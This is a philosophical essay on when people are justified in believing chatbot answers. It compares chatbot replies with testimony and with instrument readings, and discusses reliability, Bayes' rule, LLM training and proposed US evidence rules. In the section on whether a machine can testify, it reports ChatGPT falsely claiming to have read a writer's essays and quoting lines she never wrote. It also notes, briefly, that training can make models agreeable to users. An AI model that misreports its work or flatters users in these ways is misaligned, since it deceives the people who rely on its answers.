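# Believing what machines say: AI outputs, testimony and justification

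## Background: belief, testimony, instruments and language models

Many people now form beliefs by asking an AI system a question and accepting the answer. Philosophers who study knowledge ask when this is reasonable, and their answers depend partly on what kind of source the system is. For example, a man finds a small, painless lump in one testicle and asks a chatbot whether a lump can be cancer if it does not hurt. He reads that it can, that a painless lump is the most common first sign of testicular cancer, and that he should see a doctor soon. He believes the reply and books an appointment.

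*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. Finding an answer helpful is different from believing it, and poll results differ on how many users believe the answers. Gallup found that about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, according to PBS, while Digital Health Insights reported a survey in which 69% of active users trusted the answers about physical health.

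### Belief, justification and knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be true. Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of reaching for a bowl marked "sugar" that turns out to hold salt. Your belief that it held sugar was false, but you had justification for it until you tasted the coffee.

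Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that this definition is too broad, because a justified belief can be true by luck. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a well-known later case from Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a town, sees a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the town is full of papier-mâché copies, and he would have been fooled had he looked almost anywhere else, so it seems wrong to say that he knows it is a barn. A chatbot user could be in a similar position. If a chatbot gets most questions about a rare disease wrong but answers the user's question correctly, a user who believes the answer has a true and perhaps justified belief, yet seems to lack knowledge.

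Reliability is the share of a source's outputs that are true, within a stated class of questions. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* gives figures for questions like the man's. Researchers graded ChatGPT's answers to 61 questions about the disease and judged 53 fully accurate in 2024 (86.9%) and 57 in 2026 (93.4%), a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few questions. The other four answers in 2026 were partly accurate and clinically misleading.

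The definition counts only the answers a source gives, so its reliability also depends on which questions it declines. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company asked its Claude models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marked each response right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than the earlier Sonnet 5, but also gave slightly more wrong answers. A model can become more useful in this way while its reliability falls. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right, while its successor answers 80 and gets 66 right. The successor gets more questions right, but its reliability is 82.5%, down from 86%.

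A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, as the taste of salt does. John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists as rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. The man would have one if a doctor mistakenly told him that cancerous lumps always hurt. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that one's grounds support the belief, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. The man would have one if he learned that the website he used was a joke that strings medical phrases together at random. Further reasons can defeat a defeater. For example, he might then find out that the joke site was a different one with a similar name.

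Philosophers also use the word "defeater" for facts the believer is unaware of, such as the fake barns around Henry. These facts prevent a belief from being knowledge but don't remove its justification, because only a reason the person has can make it unreasonable to keep the belief.

### Being told and reading an instrument

The two standard ways of learning about the world from an outside source are testimony and reading an instrument. Testimony is someone's saying that something is so, offered to others as a reason to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes it as happening whenever one person tells something to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes this way. A belief is instrument-based when a person forms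 it by relying on the reading of a device, such as a thermometer or a fuel gauge.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes up the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction, drawn from Edward Craig, between an informant and a mere source. A thermometer is a mere source. Its owner checks whether it is calibrated, but asking whether it is honest would make no sense. With an informant, people also ask whether the person is sincere and well placed to know. They challenge what the informant tells them, accept a retraction as meaningful, and get annoyed at evasion.

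Whether a chatbot's reply counts as testimony or as an instrument reading may settle what its user needs before believing it. Some philosophers hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason not to, while others require independent grounds for trusting the speaker. Few would extend the default to an unmarked gauge of unknown make. So if the reply is testimony, perhaps the man with the lump may believe it straight away. If it is a reading, somebody should have tested the device, and arguably he should have some idea of the result. The classification also affects whom he can blame. He can reproach a person who misinforms him, perhaps by lying, but if a thermometer is wrong, he can only complain to whoever made it or looked after it.

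A chatbot has features of both a person giving testimony and an instrument. It produces sentences in ordinary language and responds to objections, sometimes with a correction. It is also a manufactured product whose developer measures its error rates, much as it would for any other device.

### How a language model produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers build the model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. This sequence is now standard, and textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follow it in their structure.

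Pretraining begins with an enormous amount of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, 85% of them from a web archive. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, based on the other tokens in the passage. It then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The study found that", it might give "participants" 8% and "women" 6%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

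The training software then compares this forecast with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 8% gives a penalty of about 2.5 and a probability of 50% gives about 0.7. The software changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process. After trillions of repetitions, the model's billions of parameters reflect much of what the text was about. They contain no information from after the last text was collected, which for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was September 2024.

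The result is a base model. It continues text, and given a question it may well produce more questions. Post-training turns it into something that answers, and developers combine several methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through the same next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good responses.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to one prompt. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores then steer the first model towards responses that people prefer. Another AI system sometimes does the ranking.
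- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a mathematics problem or a coding task, and the model gets a reward when the answer passes.

Developers of models for reasoning and long tasks often skip the preference stage, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The same source stresses that reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing kinds of attempt more frequent but cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes.

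Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Human rankings reward accuracy as far as the people ranking can recognise it. They also reward agreeableness, which Barolo connects with models' tendency to go along with what a user already thinks. Automatic checks reward correctness directly, but a program can check a sum much more easily than advice to a man with a lump.

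When he sends his question, the model computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply, and the software picks a token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance is involved. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 makes them about 0.67 and 0.33. Many recent models also generate a long stretch of working before the reply.

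Most chatbots can now also use tools. When asked for today's weather in Vienna, for example, a model can generate a structured request, such as the name of a weather service and a place. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Without a tool, the model could only reply that it has no data or make something up. Web search and running code work in the same way. The answer the man received might therefore rest on the model's parameters alone or on a hospital's web page that the software had just fetched, and he may be unable to tell which unless the reply includes a link.

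### Opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Discussions of opacity usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies to machine learning models. On this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. Opacity in this sense is relative, so a digital thermometer is opaque to most people who own one but transparent to the engineer who designed it.

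Beisbart notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do. This problem is separate from secrecy, although most companies do keep the details of their training data private. Meta has published all the parameters of its language model Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat every multiplication in it, but people can explain only fragments of how those multiplications lead from a given question to a given answer.

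People may sometimes be justified in believing an opaque system. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparison with data has shown that a high fraction of the predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing its next prediction to be true or very nearly so.

### Reasons or reliability

Two families of theory disagree about whether the believer must know about such a record or whether it is enough that the system is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* surveys both. Internalists hold, and externalists deny, that justification depends entirely on what is internal to the believer. On one common version of internalism, that means reasons she can find by reflection. Reliabilism, the externalist theory with the most direct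 bearing on machines, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say anything in its favour.

Suppose two women with the same slight experience of chatbots ask the same question. One uses a model that gets 95% of such questions right. The other has followed a bad link to a convincing imitation that gets 40% right. Both receive the same true answer, in the same words. An internalist would say that they are equally justified in believing it, while a reliabilist would say that only the first is. The second has an excuse, since she could hardly have known she was using an imitation, but many externalists insist that an excuse is not a justification.

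In 1980, Laurence BonJour argued against externalism with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour concluded that Norman is not justified, because from his own perspective nothing supports the belief. Amia Srinivasan answers with a case that she thinks supports the opposite verdict. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a polite dinner convinced that her host is racist. He is, and she has picked up on real cues, but she cannot name any of them. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified and amounts to knowledge. Other externalists accept BonJour's verdict on Norman and require something of the believer in addition to reliability.

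A chatbot user usually has more reason to trust its answers than Norman has to trust his clairvoyance. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has heard that these systems are often right and sometimes badly wrong, and has seen a few answers turn out well. An internalist can count that as a weak reason to believe an answer, but then has to say how strong a reason must be to justify belief. The belief must also be based on that reason. Someone who has read the accuracy studies but believes an answer because he hoped for it has a justification available and isn't using it.

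Reliabilists have difficulty saying which process counts. What the man with the lump did can be described as asking a chatbot, or more narrowly as asking a particular model about a particular disease, with or without web search. Each description covers a different class of outputs with its own error rate, and reliabilism alone does not determine which description to use.

### Bayes' rule

Both sides can use the same arithmetic for how far an answer should move someone's confidence. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, for a claim H and a piece of evidence E, is then:

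odds of H given E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

Suppose the man wonders whether a vitamin supplement he takes could distort the blood test his doctor will order. He gives this a probability of 0.1. He asks a source that answers yes to 95% of true claims of this sort and to 5% of false ones, and it answers yes. The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Multiplying his initial odds of 1 to 9 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 9, a probability of 19/28, or about 0.68.

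Of 1,000 claims as unlikely as this one, 100 are true and 900 are false. The source answers yes to 95 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones. So 95 of its 140 yeses, or 68%, are correct, even though 95% of its 1,000 answers are correct. Many people expect the yes to raise his confidence to 0.95, which it would have done if he had started at even odds.

The same calculation covers defeaters. Suppose a pharmacist then tells him the claim is false, and that she is ten times as likely to say so if it is false as if it is true. If her mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, this rebutting defeater lowers his confidence from 0.68 to about 0.17. An undercutting defeater changes the ratio he should use for the chatbot's answer. If he learns that the chatbot says yes to 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, its yes should have raised his confidence only from 0.1 to about 0.12.

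## Machine outputs as instrument readings

Bayes' rule helps only a person who has some idea of a source's error rates. Somebody has usually measured an instrument's error rates, but philosophers disagree about how much the user must know about them. It is also hard to say which tests would properly measure a chatbot's error rates, because it can answer any question.

### Lehrer, Sosa and Millar

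Keith Lehrer's 1995 account sets a demanding standard for learning something from an instrument. The user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy, accept its output as true, and be able to defend this against objections. Someone wearing reading glasses only has to trust her own eyes, but someone using a microscope must also accept the theory behind it. Lehrer leaves open how much the user must know about how the instrument works. Suppose a colleague suggests that a nurse's thermometer is broken. The nurse can reply that a technician checked it in March. If she also had to explain how the sensor works, few people would learn anything from a thermometer.

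Under Ernest Sosa's 2006 account, the nurse would not need the explanation. He holds that we may trust our senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument. This basis is inductive, so a user has more support for relying on an instrument the more often it turns out right. Sosa applies the same idea to speech. Nobody has direct access to another person's mind, so a hearer uses language as an instrument to learn what the speaker thinks. If Sosa is right, the man with the lump relies on an instrument whether or not the chatbot's reply is testimony. Sosa does not explain how users find out that past readings were correct, which they cannot do by consulting the same gauge again.

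Alan Millar (2009) appeals instead to the skill of reading an instrument. A driver who looks at her fuel gauge can recognise that the tank is half full because the fuel level causes the needle's position and she has learned what that position means. In Millar's sense of "indicate", a needle stuck at the halfway mark when the tank is empty indicates nothing about the fuel, although it looks the same to the driver. Millar admits that it is puzzling what entitles most drivers to read the needle this way, since they know nothing about what connects it to the tank.

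Sanford Goldberg compares relying on a device with relying on a speaker. In both cases the belief depends on a process outside the believer's head, which may be reliable. But a speaker has beliefs of her own, which she may have formed well or badly. If a passenger glances at the wrong dial and tells the driver that the tank is half full, she has been careless, and the fault carries over to the driver's belief. If the driver instead reads a gauge with a stuck needle, the gauge has not been careless, though the people who built it may have been.

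### Computational reliabilism

Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, and the scientists who use one often have no simple way of comparing its result with the world. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory of when such results justify belief, which they call computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give its central condition: a person's belief in a claim is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Durán and Formanek add that people should be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

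- Verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions.
- The record of earlier successes and failures with the same methods.
- The knowledge of experts in the field.

These sources mostly lie outside the inner workings of the computation, so a meteorologist can be justified in believing a forecast without following the billions of operations behind it. Durán has since extended the theory to some forms of machine learning.

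Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but argue that it assesses the wrong process, because a belief comes from both a computation and a person's interpretation of the result. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The software is equally accurate for both, but the more cautious person may form beliefs reliably while the novice does not.

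Schmidt and Blatt also argue that justification requires a higher rate of true beliefs when the stakes are higher. In their example, a police officer sends such a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory and studies the radiation map it produces. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who did not know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one. Their argument relies on pragmatic encroachment, the disputed view that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. An opponent can reply that the stakes do not affect whether the officer's belief is justified and only make it reckless to act without checking further.

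Their last objection concerns who can supply the reasons. A police officer cannot run a robustness analysis and may not know which experts to trust. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want institutions to act as certifiers. These would test systems against recognised standards, under public scrutiny, and check that users are trained to interpret the results. Developers would have to give the certifiers what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This still requires some transparency, but much less than a full explanation of each output.

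A strict reliabilist could accept all this as advice and still hold that an officer with no reasons has a justified belief, as long as the robot and the officer together are reliable. The objection has more force against Durán and Formanek, who already ask for reasons. It also complicates Sosa's account, which makes testimony depend on instruments, because most people who buy a thermometer trust it because of what a manufacturer or a standards body has told them.

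### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models (neural networks with many layers), but not in the way they rely on instruments or experts. He begins with the simplest justification, a good score on test data the model did not see in training. Models with equal scores can behave very differently in use, and in some fields unusual cases are so common and varied that a large test set will miss many of them. Because the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance where one will fail.

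Duede then distinguishes two sorts of instrument. Some work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation passing through a gas in an electric field frees an electron, which frees others until the charge is measurable. Users do not have to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though the optics of his day could not explain refraction. Other instruments, such as simulations, follow a procedure based on theory, and scientists can defend the equations and numerical methods even when they cannot check each step. Duede argues that a deep learning model belongs to neither group. Its output is a mathematical function of its input, with no direct causal link to the thing it describes, and nobody knows which general principles, if any, the function implements.

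The comparison with experts fails for a related reason. A physicist who can't follow a mathematician's proof may still believe the theorem, because other mathematicians have examined and understood the proof. Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. He concludes that belief in these models needs a new kind of justification, which may come from observing and experimenting on the models.

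Duede's case against track records seems too strong. People long relied on mercury thermometers because of observed correlations, which Duede accepts because mercury always expands in the same way. But a trained network with fixed parameters also computes the same function every time. People lack full knowledge of the range of inputs on which that function can be trusted, but they can have more or less of it, and AlphaFold's record, discussed above, gives them a good deal. Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) similarly argues that a sound inductive basis can make it appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain. Duede's warning matters most when a new case differs from those in the tests.

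A more recent dispute concerns the comparison with experts. A layperson cannot follow a heart surgeon's reasoning any better than a neural network's, and some philosophers infer that both deserve the same trust. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026; summary on PhilPeople), Boisseau denies that being equally opaque makes experts and AI systems equally fit for blind trust. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy was never meant to show that an AI system is an expert. On their reading, it shows that such a system could be an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than a given person to get the truth in some domain. They add that something could be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

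If they are right, a system's differences from a typical thermometer and a typical surgeon do not settle how people should treat it. People could test it as they would a device and also question it as they would a specialist. Duede could accept both labels, though, and still ask what justification they provide, since calling a system an expert as well as an instrument does not give it reasons that people can examine.

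### From a thermometer to a chatbot

A thermometer suits the instrument view on every account. A father who reads 38.6 °C can defend the reading by pointing out that he used the device as instructed, that it has agreed with other thermometers, that his child's temperature caused the reading, and that he knows what the number means. The fixed scale also makes testing easy. A manufacturer can check the device at 35 °C and 42 °C and infer how it will perform at 38 °C, because a sound thermometer's readings vary smoothly between those points. Any error is a number of degrees, often a small one.

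A machine's output can be an instrument reading even when it is a sentence. A train passenger can treat the recorded voice that announces the next station much like a gauge. The system has a small stock of recordings and plays one when the train reaches a certain point. A row of lamps on a route map would give the same information. An engineer can test every possible output by riding the line once, although a diversion might still set off the wrong recording. The announcement may also be the railway company's testimony to its passengers, since its staff decided which sentence to play where.

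A medical image classifier still has a fixed range of outputs, but nobody designed the rule that produces them. Suppose a program takes a photograph of a mole and returns the probability that the mole is a melanoma. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes such methods as learned measurement instruments. They learn from data how to turn an input into a quantity, whereas older instruments used a fixed, physically motivated function. A dermatologist cannot say how the program recognises a melanoma, so she would fail a demanding version of Lehrer's test. But she can cite validation studies, which computational reliabilism requires.

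She also has to know whether the studies covered patients like hers. Suppose the program flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 suspicious moles are melanomas, it flags 180 melanomas and 80 harmless moles, so 69% of its warnings are correct. If it screens the general public and 10 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, it flags 9 melanomas and 99 harmless moles, so only 8% of its warnings are correct. The program classifies 90% of moles correctly in both settings. But a dermatologist who assumed that 69% of its warnings were still correct when screening the public would form very unreliable beliefs, which supports Schmidt and Blatt's point about the user.

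A chatbot's output can be a sentence on any topic, and no scale connects one question with the next. The researchers who graded ChatGPT's answers about testicular cancer learned something about its accuracy on similar questions about that disease, but very little about tax law. A tester can only sample from an unlimited range of questions, and a user may not know how close his question is to any in the sample. There is also no natural measure of an error's size. A thermometer that is slightly off is still useful, but one wrong word in a chatbot's reply can reverse its advice.

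A reliability figure for single claims is a poor guide to whether a user should believe a whole reply, because one reply may contain many claims. If a reply contains 12 claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are true is about 69%.

Millar's account is particularly hard to apply to chatbots. Fuel moves a gauge's needle, but nothing in the man's body caused the chatbot to state that a painless lump can be cancer. If that fact influenced the reply at all, it did so through what doctors and patients had written, so part of the path from fact to reading is testimony. The user can also distort the reading without meaning to, because an agreeable chatbot may give the answer the user hopes for, which a thermometer does not do.

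One advantage of sentences over a bare reading such as 38.6 is that they can include reasons and links that the user can check. If he believes a chatbot's reply because he followed the link and read the hospital's page, his belief no longer depends only on the chatbot's reliability.

The station announcement seems to show that the instrument view can apply to a machine that talks. Some philosophers deny this because the view assesses the device and neglects what the sentence means. The view works for a chatbot when someone has tested the chatbot on a well-defined class of questions and the user can tell that his question belongs to that class. A certifier could run such tests on a chatbot that only answers questions about one disease. Outside such classes, the chatbot may still be an instrument, but calling it one gives the user little reason to believe what it says.

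### Machine evidence in US courts

Courts must decide which machine outputs a jury may hear and on what conditions. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in "Machine Testimony" (2017) that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, as human testimony does. A machine can mislead a jury through faulty design, a wrong input or unsound analysis, which Roth calls "black box dangers". She proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as access to the system before trial and a chance to challenge its credibility in court.

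In US federal courts, Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule clearly covers AI output that a testifying expert relies on. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worried about output that arrives without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition system but does not know how it works. Courts usually deal with doubtful second-hand statements by bringing in the speaker for cross-examination, which is impossible when the statement comes from a program.

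The committee therefore proposed Rule 707. Under the 2025 text, as quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert must meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would have had to meet them coming from a witness. The text exempts "basic scientific instruments", which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the rule, quotes as "simple scientific instruments". With either wording, the proposal would exempt a thermometer but not a machine that draws expert-like conclusions. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites an example of such a conclusion from the committee's report, an AI diagnostic report that a physician missed a diagnosis.

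Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also pointed out to critics who feared the rule would let in AI evidence without a human expert that courts can already admit it that way.

The committee's revised draft of May 2026 drops the exemption for instruments and applies only to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

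The draft's explanatory note is close to computational reliabilism. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who explains the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. The note also tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. The dermatologist had to ask the same questions, and independent evaluators would do some of what Schmidt and Blatt assign to certifiers.

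The revised draft is not in force, and the committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to publish it for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, partly because of difficulty defining AI.

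## Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could be a witness, mainly because they disagree about what testimony requires of whoever gives it. A court can put a human witness under oath, question her and punish her for perjury, but it would make no sense to do any of this with a thermometer.

Some doubt that a chatbot's reply has any meaning. An influential view going back to Paul Grice holds that meaningful language requires a speaker who intends to communicate. If chatbots have no such intentions, the man with the lump received something that only looked like a sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, concludes that chatbot outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the conventions of a language are enough to give these outputs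 their ordinary meanings. They discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked it to help her choose essays for a literary agent, and it assured her that it was reading "every word", but it had not opened the essays and it quoted lines she never wrote. The assurance was false, so it must have meant something. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself meant anything by it, and a sentence can be true or false without being anyone's testimony.

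### The usual conditions on a testifier

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only people can testify. On this view, a testifier must intend to testify, be open to normative assessment and be an appropriate object of trust. Many philosophers would add that a testifier must have beliefs and be able to express them sincerely.

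Whether a chatbot intends to inform anyone is disputed. It answers a user's question and rephrases if the user misunderstands, which is some evidence of a goal, though a sceptic can reply that the goal is the developer's. Testimony may not require that intention. According to Jennifer Lackey, an act of communication is testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information or others reasonably take the act to convey it. A private diary can be testimony about where its writer spent the war, although she never meant anyone to read it. A chatbot's reply seems to qualify in the same way, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons, because they have intentions, desires and motives. Motives do help a reader judge a diary, which is credible partly because its writer had nobody to deceive. But training that rewards agreeableness also affects how credible a chatbot is, and a user can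 allow for that without deciding whether the training gives the chatbot a motive.

Bernard Williams defended an earlier version of the belief and sincerity condition in 1973. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) recounts his argument that machines assert things only metaphorically because they cannot be insincere. A person whose mind is working properly can say the opposite of what she believes. But if a machine in the state that normally produces "it is raining" produced "it is dry", Williams thought it would have broken down. Language models make this less convincing. A chatbot told to play a car dealer who hides a fault will produce false sentences about the car, then give the correct answer when the game is over. The chatbot hasn't broken down, but it isn't lying either, since the user set up the game.

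*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further than Williams and denies that AI systems can make truthful claims at all, because their architecture and data dictate exactly what they output. If a brain's structure and history dictate what its owner says, the same reasoning would cast doubt on whether people can make truthful claims. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief imply that language agents, which store sentences in a memory and act on them, have beliefs. On Jerry Fodor's theory, roughly, beliefs are states that can be true or false and that cause behaviour, and the stored sentences fit that description. Philosophers who think belief requires consciousness would not consider this sufficient.

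In a separate experiment, *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested whether language models have learned the rule of sincerity, which is that speakers may assert only what they believe. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" could be true, yet it is absurd to assert, a puzzle named after G. E. Moore. The models had to predict what a speaker called Robin would say in 12 situations, and most seemed to apply the rule to her. A model could do this without following the rule in its own outputs.

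Testimony cannot require sincere belief, because a lying witness also testifies. Lackey uses the case of a teacher who passes on facts she does not believe to argue that hearers can even gain knowledge from such a speaker. At most, a testifier must be capable of both sincerity and insincerity.

Sanford Goldberg holds that a testifier must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent. Chatbots seem to be open to assessment as rational, since a user can object that a reply contradicts itself or that the study it cites does not support its conclusion. Nobody could criticise a fuel gauge in that way. It is much more doubtful whether a chatbot can be responsible for its errors.

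The condition of trust comes from Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which others can betray, and mere reliance, which they can only disappoint. Álvarez and Espinosa contrast a faulty speedometer with a doctor who deserves reproach for missing a common disease. They also use Paul Faulkner's account, in which a hearer trusts a speaker when he expects that his dependence on her will move her to be truthful. A man who tells a chatbot that he is frightened may get a more careful reply, but it is unclear whether anything in the system amounts to being moved by his need. But testimony does not require this kind of trust, since a detective may believe a hostile suspect because the story fits the phone records.

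How much these conditions matter depends on why testimony justifies belief. If testimony justifies belief by providing evidence, a chatbot's reply could provide similar evidence without meeting any of the conditions. On the assurance view, which Richard Moran and others defend, a speaker gives her word and so becomes a guarantor of the claim, and this assurance is the hearer's reason to believe it. Only someone who can answer for a claim can give such an assurance. Elizabeth Fricker draws on both views. She calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", yet accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated keeps her grounds for believing the announcement.

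### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output gives no such grounds on its own. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which others can hold one responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until one or more people accept responsibility for it.

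Robert Brandom explains the meaning of a claim by what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who asserts that a coin is pure copper commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. She must give reasons if challenged, and others may use her claim as a premise in their own reasoning. Her claim also commits her to acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but does not try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child has not grasped the claim and so cannot really mean it. Schlangen (2025), a linguist who draws on Brandom, adds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, from mild annoyance to loss of freedom.

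Critics can object that "responsible" changes its meaning between the first two steps. In the first, Brandom's asserter has to defend her claims or give them up, and a chatbot does something like this when a user challenges it. The second concerns moral responsibility, which Sparrow and Flenady connect with remorse and punishment. They anticipate part of the objection, writing that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green but cannot stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is out of date, since driverless cars stop at red lights and a chatbot connected to a booking system can report a cancelled flight and then rebook the passenger. Their point about responsibility remains, but asserting probably doesn't require full moral responsibility. A five-year-old who tells her father that her brother has fallen into the pond has surely asserted something.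 Sparrow and Flenady could reply that her parents already scold her for fibs and so treat her as partly responsible.

They defend the second step by arguing that people recognise remorse and suffering in faces and bodies, so if a machine looked like a filing cabinet, nobody could tell whether it felt remorse or only pretended to. They admit this is controversial, but their argument works with any reason for denying that machines are responsible, and most writers accept one. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks responsibility for a chatbot's speech seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots do not speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

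The fourth step is the weakest. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, even though nobody vouches for it. The probabilities in Bayes' rule also do not depend on anyone accepting responsibility.

Sparrow and Flenady reply with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably occur together. But she is using the parrot as a measuring instrument. She reasons from the fact that it squawked, whereas with a person she could reason from what he said. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. Someone who has watched a machine track some phenomenon may form beliefs from its outputs, but she is responsible for forming them. They add that people rarely notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually already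 vouched for the machine.

Making this reply means conceding that an output can be a reason for belief. A hiker who sees smoke is also responsible for concluding that there is a fire, but the smoke is still her reason. This leaves Sparrow and Flenady with the more modest claim that machines do not give the kind of reason that testimony gives.

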